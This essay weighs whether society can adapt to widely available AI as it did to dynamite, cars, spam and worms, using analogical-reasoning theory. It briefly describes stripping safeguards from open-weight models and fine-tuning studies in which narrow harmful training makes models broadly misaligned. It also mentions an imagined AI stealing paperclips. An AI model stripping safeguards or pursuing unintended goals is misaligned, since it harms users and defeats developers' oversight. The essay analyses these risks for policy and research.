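# Where lessons from earlier dangerous technologies stop applying to advanced AI

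## How societies have lived with dangerous technologies once they spread

A diffused technology is one so widely available that no authority can decide who has it. Cars, explosives, firearms, malicious software and strong encryption (which the United States tried for years to hold back with export controls) all reached that state or came close to it. Each was useful but also caused harm, and people kept it and found ways to limit the harm through law, engineering, policing and changes of habit. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat these cases as evidence about what will happen when very capable AI systems spread. The best-known version of this argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect society to cope with AI much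 as it coped with earlier technologies. Judging that prediction requires knowing how society coped with those technologies.

### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing who has it. The paper borrows from climate policy the distinction between cutting emissions, which tackles the cause, and adaptation, which limits the damage from the warming that happens anyway. One of its examples is smoking in Britain, which rose and then fell, though governments took decades to act after the danger was common knowledge.

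They trace any harm from AI along a chain of five steps. Their running example is spear phishing, a fraudulent email written for one particular victim:

1. Development: a company builds an AI system that can write fluent, persuasive messages.
2. Diffusion: the system becomes available to many users, a criminal among them.
3. Use: the criminal has it write emails aimed at the staff of an arms manufacturer.
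4. Initial harm: someone on the staff falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential files.
5. Impact: the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result.

Governments and companies can intervene before any of the five steps in the chain. Intervening before the first two means changing the capability or who gets it, for instance by training a system to refuse certain requests or by releasing it in stages. Intervening later counts as adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into three kinds.

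A criminal might use fake emails to try to steal an arms manufacturer's blueprints for a foreign buyer. Avoidance makes such an attack less likely. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, so that the criminal has nobody to write to, and the state can make prosecution a real prospect. Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Defence tries to make the attack fail when it comes. The company can train its staff to spot fake emails, install software that flags suspicious ones, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is inside. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, and the government might discourage engineers from working for the foreign buyer, since blueprints are often of little use without people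 who know how to read them.

The scheme also applies to harms that don't involve a break-in. If someone uses AI-made videos to mislead voters, avoidance is a law against election interference, defence is a tool that helps people recognise authentic footage, and remedy, in the extreme case, is holding the vote again. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes, for various reasons.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, look for and compare responses, then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work, which leads back to the first step. Resilience is a society's capacity to repeat this cycle. A society that does it well is resilient even to harms that nobody has yet foreseen.

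### Five precedents

Dynamite spread quickly, and legal controls followed over decades. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for blasting rock, and factories in many countries were soon making it for mines and builders. From about 1880 it became the emblem of anarchists who believed in "propaganda by the deed", the idea that a spectacular act of violence would rouse the masses. *No one is safe*, a history of the 1890s wave, recounts how a bomber known as Ravachol set off explosions in Paris and his imitators attacked the Chamber of Deputies and several cafés. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists with bombs, guns and daggers between 1880 and 1914. That count excludes Russia, where political killings ran into the thousands after the revolution of 1905. Governments first passed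 laws against the criminal use of explosives, starting with Britain in 1883, followed by Germany in 1884, Austria in 1885, Belgium in 1886 and Switzerland in 1894. Police forces then began to share information across borders, helped by a conference in Rome in 1898 and a secret protocol that ten states signed in St Petersburg in 1904. The deadliest anarchist attack came in September 1920, when a dynamite bomb on Wall Street killed more than thirty people. Permanent federal control in the United States came later still. Congress's explosives act of 1917 applied only in wartime, and the present system of licences and compulsory theft reports dates from 1970, after what the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Federal Explosives Statutes*, calls the "bombing outrages" of the late 1960s.

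Historians disagree about which measures worked. Audrey Kurth Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, which suggests that easy supply mattered a great deal. Hammes (2020), reviewing her book in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, credits regulation with reducing the bombings in Europe, while they continued in the loosely regulated United States. Jensen puts more weight on motive. In his account, good police intelligence stopped some plots, but the violence faded in France and Italy mainly because trade unions and socialist parties gave angry workers something else to join, and because politicians stopped treating the attackers as a grand menace. After an attempt on the Italian king's life in 1912, Prime Minister Giolitti refused even to use the word "anarchist". Spain, by contrast, passed special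 laws and its police treated prisoners brutally, and the bombings and assassinations continued. On either account, societies kept using explosives. The United States used 7.4 billion pounds of them in 2012, according to the ATF, the federal agency that polices the trade, and the industry has more than 10,440 licence and permit holders.

Cars spread through Britain in the twentieth century, and collisions with pedestrians rose before they fell. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall to speed limits and road-safety campaigns. Carmakers added airbags, and engineers learned from systematic records of crashes.

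The AK-47 rifle has spread further than any other firearm. Factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China supplied both legal and illegal markets, and the gun let small bands of insurgents match government troops at close range, as Hammes describes. States have responded mainly by licensing owners and dealers, and researchers still dispute how many deaths licensing prevents.

Spam spread because sending an email costs almost nothing, and scammers used it to steal people's passwords and savings. Mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and user training did much to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that none of these defenses restricts anyone's ability to write an email.

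Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, as the Morris worm did in 1988. In the 2000s, worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows, partly because so many had the same flaws, and disrupted networks around the world. Microsoft responded by turning on the Windows firewall by default and pressing users to accept automatic updates.

### What is spreading now

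An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They store what they learn as weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The companies that build frontier models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor requests and refuse some. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Bernardi and colleagues note that a small team can then cheaply remove the developer's safeguards.

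The main reason to expect AI to become a diffused technology is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps dropping. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

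An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. It can write and run code, act on websites, and hand parts of the job to other agents. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is now badly out of date, because in December 2026 agents, sometimes working in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading developers. The report recorded gold-medal results by AI on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and since then AI has proved theorems that professional mathematicians had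 failed to prove for decades. The report also found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in real cyberattacks.

### The inference from precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, both of which transformed the world. They group AI with these general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy. They see AI as a tool, not a separate species with a future of its own, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or a scientific breakthrough. They present this as the median outcome and admit that they could be wrong.

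Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on the claim that AI will change society slowly. Better AI methods, they argue, change little until someone builds a useful product on them and organisations rearrange their work around it. They compare AI to electric power. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI on the same path. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

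They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because nobody could let them learn by crashing. If consequential uses arrive at this pace, institutions will have decades to adapt.

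Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems will far outperform people who use AI, because those people become more capable as AI improves. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI systems by telling them what to do and checking the result, with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. Companies have a commercial reason to do this well. Cruise, a self-driving car firm, took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. In industries where companies lack this incentive, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation, which ended races to the bottom in mining, meatpacking and aviation.

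Their approach to deliberate misuse resembles the later steps of Bernardi and colleagues' chain. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Defences work better in the inbox, the browser and the operating system, where they have had decades to mature against human attackers. For biological weapons, the equivalent place to act is the supplier of materials and equipment. Defenders can use AI too. Google, for example, found security flaws more effectively after adding language models to its tools for testing open-source software.

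They expect the same downstream defences to help against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment could become catastrophic only if somebody gave the system significant power, and organisations normally give responsibility in stages. For example, they would not trust a robot with larger tasks if it had stolen paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible".

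Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should invest in resilience and reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI out of most hands. They argue that too many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that falling costs would force the authorities into ever harsher enforcement. They add that if the policy succeeded and everyone relied on a few models, one flaw could be exploited everywhere, as happened with the Windows worms. The measures they favour include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI and, more cautiously, competition and open-weight releases. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

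The inference is strongest when it does not depend on AI resembling any one precedent, such as dynamite or cars. It then requires only that AI's important uses reach the world through firms, hospitals and public agencies, no faster than those institutions can change, and that its harmful uses still have to get past a mail filter, a bank or a laboratory supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2026 extended the argument into a case against extraordinary government intervention, also place the burden of proof on those who expect AI to break the pattern. They grant that AI differs from past technologies in obvious ways, but they still expect the familiar patterns to hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary".

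## What makes a difference between AI and a precedent matter

Narayanan and Kapoor would stop expecting AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies if someone produced specific evidence that it won't. A list of differences isn't enough, because some differences are irrelevant. For example, cars have wheels and AI models don't, but wheels don't explain how society adapted to cars. Philosophers who study reasoning by analogy have a reasonably good account of which differences matter.

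### How an argument from precedent works

An argument from precedent is a kind of analogical argument. Someone sees that two things are alike in certain respects, knows that one has some further feature, and concludes that the other plausibly has it too. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the unfamiliar one the target. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the earth does, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that they have inhabitants too. Reid could not say which of these similarities, if any, had anything to do with life.

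In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced terms for describing this weakness. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between source and target, such as the earth and Mars each having at least one moon. Vertical relations hold within the source, such as whatever links the earth's moon to life on earth. Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of equal length do too.

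Hesse therefore wanted the vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected an analogy once the target was found to lack something essential to the source. In her example, physicists based their theory of how heat spreads through a solid on the flow of a fluid, which keeps its total quantity as it moves, but later discovered that heat does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the direction of her rule but objects that nobody can say which properties are essential without knowing what conclusion the argument is meant to support.

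Paul Bartha's theory, published in 2010, starts from that objection. He asks first what produced the result in the source, and then whether the target is missing any part of it. A missing part is a critical disanalogy, which blocks the argument, while other differences only weaken it. Easwaran's review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* applies this to the question of life on Mars. The cold mattered little once biologists found organisms living in Antarctic ice and rock. The lack of liquid water mattered a great deal until researchers learned that Mars had liquid water billions of years ago.

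Courts reason the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer responsible when a customer fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the ruling to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the ruling did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is about as much like a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is, but the workman's case lacked a fact that had helped justify the original ruling.

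A difference between AI and a precedent invalidates the comparison only if it removes something that helped to produce the past result. The same difference can therefore matter for one argument but not another. The fact that AI is software hardly affects whether the police can arrest a fraudster who uses it, but it matters a lot if the plan is for a supplier to refuse to sell a dangerous ingredient.

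Adding more precedents doesn't necessarily strengthen an argument from analogy, though textbooks advise that several analogies pointing to one conclusion are stronger than one. The case for adaptation draws on cars, explosives, spam and much else. If society coped each time by arresting whoever was responsible, another hundred such precedents would provide very little evidence about harm that nobody directed.

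Bartha also thinks a good analogy can make a conclusion plausible, in the sense of worth investigating, but can rarely do much more. Someone who likes one used car should look at another that matches it in every respect she knows about, but she'd be unwise to buy it before looking. On this view, precedents alone can't put the burden of proof on people who expect AI to be different. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they rely on a regularity across many technologies, which is closer to a statistical generalisation than to a single analogy. That is a fair reply, but their argument then depends heavily on which cases they choose.

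### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting society to adapt to widely available AI can be set out like this:

1. The harm done by earlier diffused technologies fell to levels that societies accept.
2. It fell because societies punished offenders, learned from incidents, invested in defence, and controlled dangerous inputs or recalled faulty products.
3. Each of these methods worked only under certain conditions.
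4. AI meets those conditions.

If all four are true, precedent supports the conclusion that society can live with widely available AI too. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth. The table lists each method, the condition it relied on, and the feature of AI that critics think violates that condition.

| How societies reduced harm | What the method relied on | Feature of AI said to break it |
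|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Police can trace the harm to a person who fears the penalty | AI agents act without a person directing each step, and a misaligned agent may do harm that nobody intended |
| Learning from incidents | The technology changes slowly enough for last year's lesson to fit this year's product | Developers replace their models within months |
| Investment in defence | Defenders have time to prepare, and can afford to stop most attacks | Abilities spread soon after they first appear, automation makes attacks cheaper, and one model helps with many kinds of attack |
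| Control of inputs | Serious harm takes a scarce material or a rare skill, so few of the people who want to do it can | AI can supply the skill |
| Recall | The maker can reach the copies already in use and repair or withdraw them | Nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded |

Every method in the table depends on society being able to recover from harm, because all of them let some through and several start working only after a disaster. French police caught Ravachol after his bombs had gone off, and Microsoft turned on its firewall by default after worms had already spread. No single bomb or worm did more damage than society could recover from, but if one AI-assisted attack could kill millions, a method that usually works might not be good enough.

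The conditions can also be met to different degrees. Carmakers never get every faulty car back, but recalls still save lives. So a critic has to show that the method would lose most of its effect with AI and that other methods wouldn't make up for the loss, not just that AI meets a condition less well than cars did. Showing this would remove one reason for thinking that AI won't do intolerable harm, but it wouldn't prove that AI will, and societies may invent methods that no precedent contains.

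### Whether the harm became tolerable

The first premise gets less attention than the fourth, perhaps because it looks like settled history. Some of it is settled, such as the fall in British pedestrian collisions, but whether the remaining harm is acceptable is a judgement, and people usually make it late. Road crashes still kill more than a million people a year worldwide. A government in 1900 would probably not have agreed to that figure in advance. People came to accept it after they had built suburbs, jobs and supply chains around the car, when they could hardly consider giving it up.

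If "tolerable" means whatever people put up with, the premise that earlier dangerous technologies became tolerable is true of nearly every technology still in use, and it is little reason for comfort about the next one. A stricter test would be that harm fell far below its peak, or that the benefits clearly outweigh the harm that remains. Spam and computer worms pass this test easily, and cars probably pass because of their benefits. It is doubtful that the AK-47 meets either condition, given the dispute over licensing, and the people with most reason to object to the rifle are often living through a civil war.

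Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, shows how generous the standard can become. He lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that history contains no true singularity, meaning a break so complete that existing institutions cannot govern what follows. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. Makrehchi notes its "massive demographic shifts" but counts it as absorbed by states and markets. Yet it killed most people then living in the Americas and destroyed the Aztec and Inca states. Makrehchi is more guarded about AI. He expects its typical effects to be governable but thinks its worst ones might not be.

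Lists of past dangerous technologies are also subject to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that survived while the failures are out of sight. Anyone writing a history of these technologies belongs to a society that survived them. This bias barely affects the lessons from dynamite or spam, because neither could have ended a society, so no failures are missing from the record. It matters much more for technologies whose worst outcome would leave few people to write the history.

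Makrehchi lists nuclear weapons as a danger that deterrence and treaties have kept in check, but the absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk that would make nuclear war more likely than not over the next hundred years.

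A different kind of selection affects milder cases. A list of technologies that society adapted to excludes the ones it withdrew. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer, and governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A list of only the technologies that spread and stayed cannot show that letting a technology spread was the better choice.

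### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Nuclear weapons are a strange precedent for a technology that spreads widely, because governments have worked hard to stop them spreading. They are still among the most popular comparisons in writing on AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with nuclear terms. She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, then added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that did not engage with a particular nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations.

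The 43 fall into four groups. The first covers the years around the first atomic bombs, when scientists and governments were improvising. The second covers strategy between rival powers, the third international bodies and treaties, and the fourth safety rules inside one country. The fourth group borrows from the regulation of nuclear power stations and is the most optimistic about transferring what worked.

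Hatz found broad agreement on how AI differs from nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Inspectors can measure uranium because it is a physical substance, but software is hard to detect. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI, which is also changing faster. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the bomb could do, but there is no similar agreement about AI. Some writers treat advanced computer chips as AI's uranium, since they are physical and few companies make them. Hatz reports limits to that comparison. Chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model whose weights anyone can copy.

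Her main finding is that the comparison can still be useful, because its users often aren't trying to copy a policy. Some take concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Others take warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to lock in the American lead. AI agreements that freeze one country's advantage may meet the same response. Toby Ord, citing Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, thinks developers who put off safety work until just before they build very powerful AI are wrong to assume that secrecy will give them time. The comparison also makes bold proposals for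 AI easier to raise, because serious statesmen once discussed handing the bomb to an international body.

These are real uses, although Hatz's selection rules made it likely that she would find them, because she was collecting works whose writers already thought the nuclear case had lessons to offer. Her finding also supports the argument from precedent less than it might seem to. A concept or a warning can be useful even when the two cases differ in important ways, and a difference that makes an old policy unworkable is itself a useful warning. But "Society coped before, so it will cope with AI" is a prediction, and it is justified only if whatever made coping possible before is present again.

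### Suleyman's four features

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, offered a well-known list of differences in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. They argue that a cluster of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, will be unusually hard to control for four reasons. A few people can do damage that once took an army (asymmetry), the technology improves very fast (hyper-evolution), it serves almost any purpose, good or bad (omni-use), and it increasingly acts without human direction (autonomy).

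Suleyman had often heard the argument from precedent. He recalls warning a room of technology founders about AI and watching them relax, since "solutions have always been found". He calls this pessimism aversion, a reluctance to face dark possibilities. He may be right about the psychology, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so the case against relying on precedent has to rest on the four features.

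The four features of AI that Suleyman and Bhaskar identify differ in how they affect lessons from earlier technologies. Omni-use separates AI from dynamite but not from electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Hyper-evolution threatens learning from incidents and shortens the time available for defence. Asymmetry affects how many people can do serious harm and how much harm one of them can do. Autonomy creates the most difficulty for punishment. However, Suleyman and Bhaskar chose these features to explain why containment, the ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology, is difficult. Defences that work by adaptation, such as mail filters, don't depend on containment, so a feature that defeats containment may not weaken them.

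Several reviewers thought Suleyman had exaggerated. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing *The Coming Wave* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, wrote that the book "overstates the threat" and passes over the chance that people will adapt step by step. That complaint is fair, since the book dwells on worst cases, but Worley doesn't explain why gradual adaptation would keep up. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, for *Issues in Science and Technology*, add that professional historians would find the image of technology arriving in waves simplistic. Suleyman was still worried in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he wrote that nobody yet had reassuring answers about how to contain superintelligent systems or make them pursue the right goals.

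The Yale law professor Scott Shapiro gave the most specific objections in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (2023). He pointed out that AI research has gone through "winters", long periods when progress stalled and funding dried up, and that another would give society time to adjust. No winter has come in the three years since. He also argued that law and public disgust would slow the worst uses, citing a Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The scientist received a three-year prison sentence and worldwide condemnation, and Shapiro knew of no similar case afterwards. The example does show punishment working, but on a known person who had a career to lose and had announced what he did.

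## One technology that enables many kinds of harm

Societies have mostly adapted to dangerous technologies one kind of harm at a time. The United States has one federal agency for road safety and another, the ATF, for explosives. In 1988, weeks after the Morris worm, the Pentagon's research agency set up a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries later founded their own. Each body keeps its own records, hires its own experts and monitors the places where its kind of harm can be prevented, such as explosives dealers or car factories. This worked because each technology caused a limited range of harm. Dynamite could destroy a building but couldn't be used to impersonate someone's voice, so explosives inspectors didn't need to understand fraud.

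A capable AI model doesn't fit this arrangement. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan writes that a criminal or terrorist group could use AI tools to break into computer networks, impersonate colleagues, spread fabricated news, plan a biological weapon, choose targets from public data, rehearse an attack and steer drones.

Critics of the argument from precedent make three separate claims about this generality:

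- Harms of different kinds may arrive together and compete for the same responders.
- One failure, such as the removal of a model's safeguards, may open every domain at once.
- Models may develop dangerous abilities that their developers never planned.

### Harms that arrive together

Organizations that deal with different harms often rely on the same people. Detectives and computer-security staff work on fraud as well as hacking, and a hospital may have to treat victims of an outbreak while it recovers from a cyberattack.

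An invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose a country's response teams can close 100 cases a week, and one wave of attacks brings 120. Any backlog at the end of a week grows by half before the next week begins, because stolen passwords lead to further thefts. The table gives the number of cases waiting at the start of each week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
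| One wave | 120 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two waves at once | 240 | 210 | 165 | 98 | 0 |
| Three waves at once | 360 | 390 | 435 | 503 | 604 |

The teams finish all the work in six weeks if the three waves come two weeks apart, but they never catch up if the waves come together, because any backlog above 300 grows faster than they can reduce it.

Fraudsters, hackers and terrorists have different motives and little reason to strike in the same week, so their attacks are unlikely to coincide exactly. But a new model could raise the ordinary workload in several fields, leaving response teams too little spare capacity to contain even a single wave of cases. If the teams can close 100 cases each week and everyday crime takes up 60, they can close only 40 cases from a wave of 120. The remaining 80 grow back to 120 by the next week, so the wave never shrinks.

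The example assumes that everyone relies on the same responders. A bank's fraud desk and a laboratory supplier's compliance office share hardly any staff, so an overload at one wouldn't slow the other. The danger is greatest where responders are shared, such as cybercrime investigators or hospitals.

### One failure that opens every domain

Someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards to get help with fraud may end up with a model that will also help with malicious software.

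The same worry applies to models that nobody has tampered with, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on a few of them. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and models from different companies may also share weaknesses because they have become similar.

Some experiments suggest that bad behaviour can spread between domains inside a single model. They use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes tests on Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model that handles text and images. After fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow field, the model also misbehaved on unrelated tasks, and it misbehaved far more in tests that included images than in text-only tests. Harmful examples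 had a substantial effect even when they made up a tenth of the training data, and neither of the two countermeasures tested removed the bad behaviour completely.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a weaker effect from the same kind of experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 12 open-source models. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, but only two of the other 12 did so consistently, and those were among the largest. Models also learned the narrow task before becoming misaligned. Those trained on insecure computer code for 40 steps became misaligned on unrelated questions, while those stopped at step 8 had learned the task and stayed aligned. Stopping early could help a company avoid misaligning its model by accident, but it would not prevent a criminal from misaligning one on purpose.

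A developer that keeps its weights private can build separate barriers for separate domains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with Fable 5. Programs called classifiers look for requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model, so users get about as much help with hacking as the weaker model can give. Anthropic considers these safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. Someone who broke them would get more help with hacking but would still face any separate barrier around biology. The claim that one failure opens every domain is much stronger for open-weight models than for models kept on a company's servers.

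### Abilities nobody planned

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and agrees that the economic figures so far look like those of an ordinary technology. But he contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He takes seriously the possibility that AI will build better versions of itself and quickly gain frightening new abilities.

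Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* By their account, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings new risks, but that AI is abnormal even by that standard because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. They read him as defending laws that would use danger as grounds to stop companies from selling AI products.

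The best evidence for Thompson's view is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's skill at hacking came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, and that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair flaws in their software before similar models became widely available.

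*Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* argues that emergent abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure them. Suppose a test has ten steps and gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will pass about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent a step it passes 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it passes 90 per cent of the time. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. The objection is right about measurement, but the ability to cause harm can still rise suddenly, because a ten-step cyberattack also fails unless all ten steps work.

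A better reply to Thompson is that people can foresee an ability that nobody planned. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has measured models' hacking skills since 2023 and has made its tests harder as the models improved. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Anyone following those results had reason to expect a model like Mythos Preview, whatever Anthropic was training it to do. Thompson's argument is strongest for abilities that nobody thinks to test. Testers also underestimate some abilities they do test. Bengio and colleagues mention models that showed more hacking skill than pre-release tests had found, once outsiders connected them to better supporting software.

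### Earlier general-purpose technologies

Electricity, computing and the internet were also general technologies, so generality alone doesn't set AI apart from them. A power cut stops trains, banks and hospitals at once, and societies manage that risk with measures such as backup generators. But electricity doesn't give people expertise in subjects such as chemistry. Computers can serve almost any purpose, though for most of their history somebody had to write a program for each one, and criminals who couldn't program had to buy or copy other people's work.

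The internet is the closest precedent. It helped fraudsters, hackers, propagandists and would-be bombers within a few years of each other. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to make it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story as a warning against panic.

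However, the internet gave people instructions that they still had to find, understand and follow. AI does part of that work. Bengio and colleagues describe models that tailor advice to a novice's situation, correct mistakes over live video, and supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI's generality also lets it spread without anyone's permission. The paper is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress than they do. A hospital must buy and install a sepsis predictor and train its staff to use it, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. The paper's examples are doctors, lawyers and programmers, but criminals don't need an institution's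 approval either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

AI therefore differs from the internet mainly because it is both general and already skilled. This makes all three claims more serious, because many specialist bodies may have to adjust to the same new model within months.

### Where specialised defences still work

Narayanan and Kapoor reply, as they do about phishing, that defenses should target the later steps of an attack. For biological weapons, governments can already have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whichever AI model the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

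The reply holds up well for biological weapons, where the evidence is hard to interpret. One model did better than 94 per cent of experts at finding faults in virology procedures, according to Bengio and colleagues. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But laws and treaties limit what can be tested, so researchers often study harmless substitutes, and trials of how much AI helps novices have had mixed results. Only 3 per cent of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguard, so the physical steps of making a weapon have to provide much of the protection.

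Bengio and colleagues have much firmer evidence of harm from fraud. Criminals have used cloned voices and fake video to make executives transfer millions, and in one study listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the full extent of this fraud, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report it. But a thief usually needs a bank to move the money, and the bank can delay a suspicious payment or ring the customer. Fake sexual images, however, do harm as soon as they circulate, sometimes even if everyone knows they are fake. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said someone had made such images of them.

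The evidence on manipulation comes mostly from experiments. In a study of nearly 77,000 people, AI shifted opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found little sign of widespread or especially effective manipulation. Only about 1 per cent of the content that social media users saw flagged as misleading was labelled as AI-made. A propagandist still has to reach an audience, which often costs more than producing the message.

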